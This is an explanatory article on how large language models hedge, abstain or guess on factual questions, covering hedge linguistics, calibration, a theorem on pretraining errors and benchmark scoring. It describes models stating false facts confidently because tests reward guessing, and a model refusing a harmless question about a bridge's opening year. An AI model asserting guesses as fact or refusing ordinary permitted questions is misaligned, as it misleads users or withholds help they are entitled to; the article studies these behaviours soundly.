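# Hedging and factual commitment in large language models

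## Answering, hedging and declining to answer

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. Many people now look up facts with chatbots that run on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model can respond to a factual question by stating an answer flatly, softening it with a word such as "probably", or giving no answer. A flat answer carries factual commitment, meaning that it makes a checkable claim and the speaker is plainly wrong if the claim is false. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens this commitment. Models differ a good deal in how often they give each kind of response, and the wording of a response reveals little about the reason. A firm tone may come from solid knowledge, from a poor sense of where that knowledge ends, or from a style that training rewarded.

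### Five responses to one question

Suppose someone asks a model what year the Mill Lane footbridge opened in the village of Harfold. The bridge and the village are invented, but assume that the answer is 1934 and that few documents mention the bridge. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) concentrates on obscure facts like this, because tests built on well-known facts can hide how often models fail.

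Asked when a place opened, a model might write "It opened in 1934" without hedging. If the year is wrong, the answer is a hallucination, a plausible false statement presented as fact. It does more harm than giving no answer because nothing in it prompts the asker to check.

A model that says a bridge "probably opened in 1934" can be wrong about the year or about how much doubt is warranted. If the bridge opened in 1936, the year is wrong, but the reader was warned. Yona and colleagues would reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors and treat this one as a failed hypothesis. Whether "probably" conveys the right amount of doubt can only be judged over many answers. Claims with that word should be true more often than not, but less often than claims without a hedge. If the model hedges every answer, the hedge no longer distinguishes the doubtful ones. A hedge can also leave unclear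 which part of an answer is in doubt. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, point out that "probably March 10, 1879" doesn't specify whether the doubt concerns the day, the month or the year.

A vaguer answer avoids that problem. "It opened in the 1930s" is more likely to be true than "1934" and states a weaker claim without a hedge, though it is still wrong if the bridge opened in 1929. It is also useless to someone engraving a plaque, and any answer becomes useless if the range is wide enough. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, borrow the example of an economist who forecasts inflation of "0% to 80%", which is almost certainly correct but helps no one. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, note that standard tests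 of language models compare an answer with references at only one level of detail, although "August 4, 1961" and "1961" both correctly answer when Barack Obama was born. They also found that models generating text in the usual way tend to give specific answers that are often incorrect.

Ellinger and Groh put numbers on the trade-off. Their score for a correct date measures how far the answer narrows down a window of 1,000 years. If the answer covers $w$ years, the score is

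$$G = \frac{\log(1000/w)}{\log(1000 \times 365)}$$

so that an exact day earns 1, a year about 0.54, a decade about 0.36 and a century about 0.18. Giving no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer costs 1 point however vague it was. Take a model that is 50% sure of 1934 and 90% sure of the 1930s. "1934" has an expected score of 0.5 × 0.54 − 0.5 = −0.23. "In the 1930s" has 0.9 × 0.36 − 0.1 = 0.22, which beats both the exact year and silence. The size of the penalty is a judgement about how much harm a false date does. Without any penalty, guessing 1934 would score better than saying nothing.

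A model abstains when it gives no answer because it does not know or is not sure, as in "I don't know when it opened." An abstention makes no claim about the bridge, so it cannot be false about the bridge. It is the right response if the model has no reliable answer, but it withholds a correct answer if the model would have said 1934. Either way, the asker still lacks a date but knows to look elsewhere, such as in the county archive.

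If a model is asked what year a bridge opened and replies "I can't help with questions about infrastructure", it is refusing on the basis of a rule about content. A sensible rule might well cover a request for the best place to put explosives on the bridge, but none would cover the year it opened, so the refusal is the same mistake whether or not the model knows the date.

Abstentions and refusals can look alike. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by their grounds. A model that refuses for safety reasons may be able to answer, while a model that abstains lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention more broadly, as any refusal to answer, whether because of the question, the model's knowledge or human values. It also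 includes cautious disclaimers and responses in which the model says it cannot answer and then guesses. An "abstention rate" under that definition can therefore include refusals and some hedged answers, so it is not comparable with a count of "I don't know" responses.

Some questions cannot be answered as asked. A question about the Harfold footbridge may be ambiguous because Harfold has two, or rest on a false premise because the council abandoned the project before the bridge opened. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) assembles 20 datasets of such questions, including ones that are underspecified, rest on false premises or have no known answer. A good response to a false premise corrects it, which itself requires factual knowledge. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) treats ambiguity, limits of knowledge and safety as separate reasons for not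 answering, although their patterns of activity inside the models partly overlap.

### Hedges and boosters

The study of hedges began in linguistics, and at first it had little to do with doubt. Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, used the term for "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy", and argued against the logician's assumption that a sentence is simply true or false. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch Heider, who had people rank animals by how well they matched their idea of a bird. Robins came first, followed by eagles, chickens and penguins, with bats near the bottom. Lakoff then considered how "sort of" applies to animals on this scale. "A robin is sort of a bird" is false, because a robin is a bird without question. "A chicken is sort of a bird" is true or very nearly true, and "A cow is sort of a bird" is false. Here "sort of" marks how well an animal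 fits the category, so a speaker can use it without being unsure about the animal.

Late in the paper, Lakoff turns to sentences like "I suppose that Harry is coming", which he calls hedged assertions, crediting the observation to the linguist Robin Lakoff. In 1982, Prince and colleagues named the two kinds of hedge approximators and shields. Approximators change the content of a claim, as in "the bridge opened around 1934". Shields weaken the speaker's commitment to a claim without changing its content, as in "I think the bridge opened in 1934". *Hedging in different types of discourse*, by Gribanova and Gaidukova, applies this classification to interviews and political speeches. Research on language models mostly concerns shields. "In the 1930s" works like an approximator, so an answer that uses it can be vague and still fully committed.

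Boosters, such as "certainly" or "definitely", strengthen commitment. The applied linguist Ken Hyland studied them together with hedges in academic prose, first in 56 research papers and interviews with academics (Hyland (1998), in *Boosting, hedging and the negotiation of academic knowledge*) and later in 240 articles from eight disciplines. In the larger collection, Hyland, in *Disciplines and Discourses*, counted 14.5 hedges and 5.8 boosters per 1,000 words. Marketing papers had 20.0 hedges per 1,000 words and mechanical engineering papers 8.2. Philosophers used more boosters than anyone else and also more hedges than most, which suggests that these counts don't simply measure how sure writers are. One sociologist told Hyland that "even when I'm uncertain I want to be behind what I say". Hyland argues that in fields with fewer agreed methods, writers have to argue harder for their claims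 and leave readers more room to object.

Language models learned to write from human text, in which people hedge for reasons other than doubt, so the number of hedges in a model's output is weak evidence of how uncertain it is. Some hedges are for politeness. Lakoff's example is a sergeant who tells a private "You might want to close that window", which is an order. A chatbot that replies "you might want to double-check that date" to a user who wrote 1834 may also have no doubt that the date is wrong. Other hedges protect the company that runs the model, such as advice to consult a professional. Others are habit, such as "it is generally believed that" before a fact nobody disputes. Hedges indicate uncertainty only if they tend to appear more often when the model is less sure. Testing this requires a measure of the model's confidence that does not depend on its wording.

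### Knowledge, self-knowledge and wording

Psychologists who study human memory faced the same problem earlier. According to Goldsmith and colleagues, a person who answers from memory first retrieves a candidate answer, then monitors how likely it is to be correct, and then decides whether to report it and in how much detail. Earlier experiments by Koriat and Goldsmith had separated these processes. Participants had to answer every general question in one condition and could skip questions in the other, with, for example, a 25-cent bonus for each correct answer and a 25-cent penalty for each wrong one. When they could skip questions, a larger share of their answers was correct, but they gave fewer correct answers in total. When the penalty rose to ten times the bonus, they skipped more. Neither the option to skip questions nor the higher penalty changed how well they remembered. People who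 monitored well gave up fewer correct answers to gain accuracy, because the answers they withheld were mostly wrong.

The simplest rule for choosing the level of detail is to give the most precise answer that feels sure enough. *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* adds a second requirement, that the answer be informative enough to be worth giving. Someone who can't meet both requirements at once has to choose between an informative answer they aren't sure enough of and a safer one that is too vague to be useful.

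The same distinction applies to language models, provided that the mental terms mean no more than the following. A model knows a fact if it can produce the right answer. Its self-knowledge, which researchers often call metacognition, is the degree to which signals inside it distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Its wording is what it writes, given its knowledge and self-knowledge. Each of the three can change without the others changing. Yona and colleagues argue that models have improved on factual questions mostly by storing more facts, and little by getting better at recognizing which facts they lack. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes a gap between self-knowledge and wording, where reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, register internally that a problem has no solution but still fail to say so. *Generalization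 of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the broader point that models appear to have internal signals of uncertainty and often fail to convey them.

In an invented example, two models get the same 100 questions, and each model's best guess is right on 60 of them.

| Responses to 100 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flat answers, right | 60 | 44 |
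| Flat answers, wrong | 40 | 3 |
| Hedged answers, right | 0 | 14 |
| Hedged answers, wrong | 0 | 8 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 31 |
| Share of flat answers that are true | 60% | 94% |

Model B gives 58 right answers to Model A's 60, but it states 3 false answers as fact, compared with Model A's 40. A test that counts only right answers would still rank Model A first. The table does not show why Model A never hedges. It may have no usable signal of its own uncertainty, or it may have the same signal as Model B but fail to use it. These two problems need different fixes, and counting Model A's unhedged answers cannot show which one it has.

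### Confidence, calibration and grounding

Intrinsic confidence is how strongly the model itself favours an answer. Researchers estimate it from the probabilities the model assigns to words, or by asking the same question many times and measuring how often the answers agree. Ellinger and Groh sampled 20 answers to each question about a person's dates and places, and took the most detailed value that at least 16 of them supported. If the sampled birth dates for Albert Einstein disagree about the day and month but nearly all fall in 1879, the model should answer "1879". A model can have high intrinsic confidence in a false answer, since it can repeat the same false association every time.

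Expressed confidence is how sure the text sounds. It can be a number ("90% confident") or words ("It is likely that"), according to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026). *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) distinguishes it from perceived confidence, which is the impression readers form. Annotators gave each English phrase a range of probabilities, on average 23 percentage points wide, so a word like "probably" doesn't correspond to a single probability.

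A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the claims it holds at 70% confidence are true. The term applies to both intrinsic and expressed confidence, and a model can be well calibrated on one but not the other. Even perfectly calibrated confidence can be useless for deciding which answers to trust. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer. Identifying wrong answers requires discrimination, meaning higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. In a simulation with discrimination typical of published methods, Yona and colleagues found that cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by abstaining meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. Model B, which lost 2 out of 60, is an idealized case with much better discrimination.

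Grounding is the support a claim has in a source, either a document the user supplied or reliable evidence about the world. These sources can conflict. If the user pastes in a leaflet that misprints the bridge's opening year as 1943, the answer "1943" is grounded in the leaflet but false.

### How training enters

Each stage of a model's training can affect its knowledge, self-knowledge and wording differently. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, which gives it most of its factual knowledge. Wen and colleagues found no research on abstention at this stage when they surveyed the field in 2024. Instruction tuning then trains the model on example requests paired with good responses. Including examples of "I don't know" teaches it to abstain, though Wen and colleagues report that it may then abstain too often. Terranova and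 colleagues found that instruction tuning made confidence estimates from inside the model less well calibrated, but confidence stated in the text better calibrated. Preference training uses judgements of which of two responses is better. Usually, a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these judgements and scores outputs during training. Reward models tend to favour confident answers, according to earlier work cited by Terranova and colleagues. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can verify, such as mathematics or programming, and training strengthens whatever led to correct results. Kirichenko and colleagues found that fine-tuning for reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science questions. However, they compared the effects of reasoning training as a whole, so the drop cannot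 be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

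## How pretraining and test scoring encourage guessing

Language models produce false statements straight after pretraining, and later training reduces these errors without eliminating them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that pretraining creates the errors because a model that fits the statistics of text will produce some dates and names it had no way of learning. They argue that the errors persist because most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who choose models by test score end up with models that guess. Theorems support their explanation of how the errors arise, but their explanation of why the errors persist combines simple arithmetic with a claim about how developers behave, for which the evidence is much weaker.

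### Why error-free text still leads to errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the preprint of the article, describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, none in the right season.

Some errors like this come from false statements in the training text, but the theorem assumes that all the training text is true. A model can trivially avoid errors by always outputting "I don't know" or by reciting a training document at random. Such a model is not very useful as a model of language, so the theorem has to show that a model that fits the training text well will still make mistakes.

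The proof compares writing valid text with the easier job of sorting text into valid and invalid. It divides a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts $V$ and errors $E$. The training text follows a distribution $p$ that never produces an error. The error rate, err, is the probability that a text drawn from the model's distribution $\hat{p}$ is an error.

For the sorting task, half of the items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can do this task. It labels a text valid if it gives the text a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors, and invalid otherwise. The share of items it labels wrongly is $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". The theorem is

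$$\text{err} \ge 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. Let $T$ be the set of texts that the model labels valid. Then $\delta = |\hat{p}(T) - p(T)|$ is the gap between how often the model's output falls in $T$ and how often training text does.

The model can misclassify an error as valid. Each such error adds $1/(2|E|)$ to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, but the model generates it with a probability above $1/|E|$, which is more than twice as much. The model can also misclassify a valid text as an error because it gives that text a probability of at most $1/|E|$. If much of the training text has a probability this low under the model, then a small $\delta$ means that much of the model's output does too. Valid texts with such low probability can make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's total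 output, so the rest of its low-probability output must be errors.

For example, there are 365 possible statements about the date of one person's birthday, of which 1 is true and 364 are false. A model with no information gives each a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels all of them as errors. It is right about every false statement and wrong about the true one, which makes up half of the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. No statement is in $T$, so $\delta$ is 0. The bound is then 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both of which round to 99.7%.

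If "I don't know" counts as a valid text, a model that always produces it never errs. But if the training text always states the date, all of the model's output is in $T$ and none of the training text is, so $\delta$ is 1 and the bound no longer rules anything out. A model can therefore avoid errors on unlearnable facts only if $\delta$ is large.

Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small because it minimizes a loss that grows when the model gives low probability to text that occurs. If the model gave the texts in $T$ too much or too little total probability, multiplying their probabilities by a common factor would lower the loss, so training would not have reached a minimum. Kalai and colleagues describe a small $\delta$ as a weak form of calibration. It concerns the probabilities of whole texts at one cut-off, and is much looser than calibration in the usual sense.

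The theorem does not rule out later training that raises $\delta$ and removes the errors. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this in the preprint with a program that never hallucinates because it looks up answers in a fixed database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. They also reprint an OpenAI plot showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

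### Facts that appear only once

$\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ depends on the material. Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can tell right spellings from wrong ones almost perfectly and rarely misspells. For arbitrary facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove that the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about national capitals, which appear many times in the training text.

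In the proof, the errors fall on facts that the model never saw, not on facts it saw once. The once-seen facts are used to estimate how many unseen facts there are, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose someone reads 1,000 birthday notices drawn at random from a huge archive, and 200 of them concern people who come up only once. So many single appearances mean that the archive still holds many people the reader hasn't seen, and the chance that the next notice concerns one of them is about 200/1,000, or 20%.

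The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, and sr, the singleton rate, is the number of facts seen only once divided by $N$. $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday. With a singleton rate of 20% and $\delta = 0$, the bound is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million.

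The proof is in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Training gives the model no information about the birthday of a person it never saw, so the birthday can be treated as drawn at random after training ends. The model's expected error rate on that person is then one half, however it sorts dates into valid and invalid. The supplement also shows that the bound is nearly tight. A learner that memorizes every fact it sees, and guesses uniformly at random among the possible answers for the rest, has an error rate of about sr.

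That learner also abstains on unseen questions exactly as often as writers do in the training text. Adding more "I don't know" answers to that text would not solve the problem by itself, because the model would learn how often writers decline to answer, which depends on what the writers knew rather than on what the model doesn't know.

These results rest on simplifying assumptions. Kalai and colleagues assume that the questions put to the model follow the same distribution as those in its training text. They call this unrealistic and expect error rates to be higher in practice, where the distributions differ. They also assume that each fact is independent of everything else, although a person's first name, for example, gives some clue to their decade of birth. They cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely corroborate the link between facts seen only once in training, calibration and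 hallucination.

The bound also doesn't cover errors with other causes. Researchers publicize their papers, so most references appear many times in the training data, yet models have often made up references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. Letter counting is another example. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Such models read text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting individual letters harder. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and got the correct answer, 1.

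### When a guess beats "I don't know"

Later training could teach a model to abstain on the facts it lacks. Whether that improves its test scores depends on the marking. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. A model whose answer has a probability $q$ of being right expects $q - (1-q)L$ points from answering. That is better than the 0 for abstaining when

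$$q > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The value $t$ is the confidence threshold. Take a model that is 60% sure that the Harfold footbridge opened in 1934.

| Penalty for an error | Confidence threshold | Expected score for "1934" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | 0.60 − 1.20 = −0.60 | Abstain |

When a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, even a guess that is unlikely to be right is worth making. OpenAI's research summary, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives the example of a model that guesses "September 10" for an unknown birthday. The guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while abstaining always earns zero. Web search doesn't remove this incentive, because guessing still scores better on average than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

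For Koriat and Goldsmith's memory experiments, the same formula gives a threshold of 50% when the penalty equalled the bonus and 91% (10/11) when the penalty was ten times the bonus. A penalty of 1 also reverses the ranking of the invented Models A and B. Model B scores 47 points and Model A scores 20 if hedged answers count like any others.

### What popular benchmarks reward

To find out how common penalty-free marking is, Kalai and colleagues examined four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025, which together covered ten benchmarks. Two of them, HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combined existing tests. The other two each ranked models on a single test, either SWE-bench or Humanity's Last Exam.

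| Benchmark | Task | Marking | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level questions | Multiple choice | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions from many subjects | Multiple choice | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 varied tasks | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning | Multiple choice | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Match with a reference answer | None |
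| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | Match with a reference answer | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions | Check of each instruction | None |
| SWE-bench | Repairing software | Tests pass or fail | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in dozens of fields | Multiple choice or match with a reference answer | None |
| WildBench | Real user requests | Score from 1 to 10 by a model | Partial |

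Even WildBench may favour a guess. Its grading instructions give 3 or 4 points to a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a fluent answer with a false date.

The survey shows that scoring on the best-known tests gives models no reason to abstain, but most of these tests have little to do with recalling facts. IFEval, for example, asks for a summary of a set length without commas, which requires almost no factual knowledge. The survey can explain false birthdays only if a habit of guessing that raises scores in mathematics or programming carries over to questions about people and places. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models abstained less after reasoning training, which is consistent with such a carryover but doesn't establish it.

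### SimpleQA and two OpenAI models

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, does distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues built it at OpenAI and described it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Human trainers wrote questions with a single answer that would not change over time, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. They kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong. A second trainer then answered it without seeing the first answer, and the team dropped it if the two answers disagreed. A third trainer checked 1,000 questions, and from the results Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty, for example because reputable sources give different dates.

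A language model grades each SimpleQA response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even if it hedges. If the year is wrong, "I think it was 1936, but I'm not sure" gets the same grade as "It was 1936". SimpleQA can therefore measure whether a model abstains at the right times, but it gives no credit for appropriate hedging.

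Wei and colleagues also report a single score, the F-score. It is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. For a model that answers $A$ of $N$ questions and gets $C$ right, this works out as

$$F = \frac{2C}{N + A}$$

Answering one more question raises a model's F-score, $F$, if the answer's chance of being right is above $F/2$. A model with an F-score of 30% gains by guessing whenever it is more than 15% sure, so the F-score discourages only guesses that are very unlikely to be right. Wei and colleagues, who credit Kalai with spotting the problem, point out that a fixed penalty for errors would avoid it, although the size of the penalty is somewhat arbitrary. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later corrected labels, removed near-duplicates and balanced the topics in a 1,000-question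 version, but still reported an F-score. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6, so it would gain by guessing whenever it had a better than 28% chance of being right.

OpenAI used SimpleQA to compare GPT-5-thinking-mini with o4-mini, an older reasoning model. The last three rows of the table follow from the rows above them.

| Result on SimpleQA | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
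| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Right, as a share of answers given | 24% | 46% |
| Average score with a penalty of 1 | −0.51 | −0.04 |
| Average score with a penalty of 3 | −2.01 | −0.56 |

o4-mini is two points more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini but makes almost three times as many errors. OpenAI defines the hallucination rate as the share of all questions answered wrongly, which is 75% for o4-mini and 26% for GPT-5-thinking-mini. AA-Omniscience excludes fully correct answers from the total, so by its definition the rates would be about 99% and 33%. With any substantial penalty for wrong answers, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores far higher than o4-mini, though both models would have scored better by never answering.

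Kalai and colleagues ran a similar comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, then repeated it with an instruction to guess. Without the instruction, GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% of questions, wrong on 20.8% and gave no answer to 63.2%. With it, GPT-5-mini was right on 21.8%, wrong on 76.7% and gave no answer to 1.5%. That put it ahead of o4-mini, which was right on 20.6% without the instruction and 20.2% with it. The older model had led at first because it guessed more often.

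The same figures show that GPT-5-mini had some usable signal of its own uncertainty. The instruction led it to answer an additional 62% of the questions, approximately, but the share it got right rose by only about 6 percentage points, so roughly 9% of the extra answers were right. Of the answers it had given without the instruction, 43% were right. This means it had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

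### Putting the marking rule in the question

A hidden penalty for wrong answers would make tests reward guessing less, but a model cannot adjust to a penalty it cannot know. No single penalty suits every question either, since a made-up weight limit for a lift does more harm than a made-up meaning for an acronym. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, test questions that tell the model how errors and abstentions will be scored. Some national examinations for people have long done this. A question could state that a correct answer earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1 point, or that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer. The 75% rule sets the same confidence threshold for answering as a 3-point penalty for errors. With the rule stated, one model can in principle do best at every penalty, by guessing when errors carry no penalty and withholding guesses when the penalty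 is high.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations* reports a test of this on all of SimpleQA, run in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The guide to reproducing the paper's experiments lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5, so it is unclear which model produced the results reported for GPT-5.

The experiment tested whether a developer going by the scores would adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. In this method, the model answers the question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains. The table gives average scores, where 1 is perfect.

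| Model | Consistency check | No penalty, rule not stated | Penalty 1, rule not stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | No | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | No | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
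| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

On the bare questions, the check lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it every time. But for Gemini 3 Pro, the error rate (accuracy minus the penalty-1 score) also fell, from about 28% to 9% of questions, while accuracy fell by 10 points. For Claude Opus 4.5, the error rate fell from about 30% to 20%, while accuracy fell by 3 points.

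When the question stated the rule, the check helped every model at every penalty, and Kalai and colleagues take this as the case for open rubrics. Two details weaken that case. With a penalty of 1, the check already helped when the models weren't told about the penalty, so penalising errors would have been enough there. With no penalty, under the stated rule the model should never abstain, so the researchers replaced the check with a step in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The gains of 1 or 2 points with no penalty come from that step.

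Without the check, stating a penalty of 1 raised all four models' scores, so the models did respond to the rule. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four scored below zero. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, although the stated rule made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Missing information about the marking scheme therefore cannot fully explain why they guess. Either they cannot judge well enough which answers clear the threshold, or training has left them with a tendency to answer that an instruction only partly overcomes.

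### How far leaderboards explain the guessing

If a test gives nothing for abstaining, a model that guesses will on average outscore an otherwise identical model that doesn't. It is less clear that this has made today's models guess. Kalai and colleagues write that developers in effect optimize scores throughout development, when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. But they don't document a developer rejecting a more cautious model because it scored lower on accuracy, or compare models developed under different scoring systems. Their experiment shows which option accuracy would favour, but not how much weight developers give to accuracy. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but says they set the wrong incentives.

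Differences between models also suggest that leaderboards leave developers considerable freedom. In Wei and colleagues' 2024 results, Claude 3 Haiku did not attempt 75% of SimpleQA questions and GPT-4o did not attempt 1%, although their developers faced much the same public benchmarks. OpenAI followed o4-mini with a small GPT-5 model that abstained on half of the questions, before anyone had reformed the leaderboards. The incentive may still push every developer towards guessing, with some resisting it more than others. Training otherwise identical models with and without a reward for abstaining would test the incentive's effect directly.

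Developers may also have a commercial reason to avoid abstention, which new marking rules would not remove. People who ask a chatbot a question usually want an answer, and may turn to a competitor if they often get "I don't know". An abstention rate of 52% on SimpleQA overstates how often users would get that reply, because the benchmark's questions were chosen from those that models tend to get wrong. But caution does lose correct answers, as the simulation by Yona and colleagues showed.

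Kalai and colleagues accept that the right trade-off depends on the situation, and open rubrics would let the person asking set it. They acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model that handles stated penalties perfectly could still misjudge how much an error matters to someone who just asks when a bridge opened. Questions without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use, and Kalai and colleagues allow that such questions could test whether a model judges the stakes correctly, if the scoring suits the context.

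Epoch AI, a prominent research group that runs its own tests of models, has since adopted part of the proposal. In August 2026 it began adding an instruction to every question in its version of SimpleQA Verified. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, the instruction tells models that wrong answers carry no penalty and asks for a single best guess, which makes it an open rubric with $L = 0$. Without the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined to answer 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Across the models that Epoch AI retested, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%. Cautious models no longer lose accuracy points by abstaining, so the ranking is a fairer measure of what models know, but it no longer shows when they would choose to abstain.

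## How models differ on short factual questions

Epoch AI now tells models to guess on SimpleQA Verified, which makes it a test of what they know. Artificial Analysis, an AI testing company, instead encourages models to admit ignorance on its AA-Omniscience benchmark and takes a point off for each wrong answer. The AA-Omniscience results suggest that knowing more facts and avoiding false statements are largely separate abilities. As of December 2026, the model with the most right answers, Claude Fable 5.2, gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. Two Gemini 4 models give a wrong answer to about 4% of the questions they don't get right.

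### Writing and filtering the questions

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions, and people reviewed and validated them. The agent took facts from official documentation and other authoritative publications, using the most recent version where possible. Each question has one short answer, such as a name, date or number, and specifies the answer's format.

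The agent then revised or discarded questions that were ambiguous or that depended on one text. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a 2020 Privy Council case. It dropped a question about the exact date the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer is a detail of the source rather than knowledge about Python.

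Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer. They tested the questions on models from many leading developers and used the results to keep the set difficult. As with SimpleQA, the error rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a model errs on the questions people usually ask. The set is also limited to English, and many of its sources are from English-speaking countries. GPT-5 produced the wording, so it may suit GPT-5 and related models.

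### One prompt and four grades

Models answer without web search or documents. The prompt names the topic and asks for the answer without explanation. It also tells the model to say if it doesn't know or needs more context, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Jackson and colleagues summarize this as an instruction to answer only if confident, but the prompt's wording is milder.

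The prompt also leaves out the size of the penalty. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so the confidence threshold for answering is 50%, but a model can't work that out from the prompt. A model that abstains unless it is 90% sure and one that answers whenever it is 30% sure could both be following the instruction. AA-Omniscience is therefore only partly an open rubric. It also tests very little hedging, because a model that gives just the answer can't add "probably".

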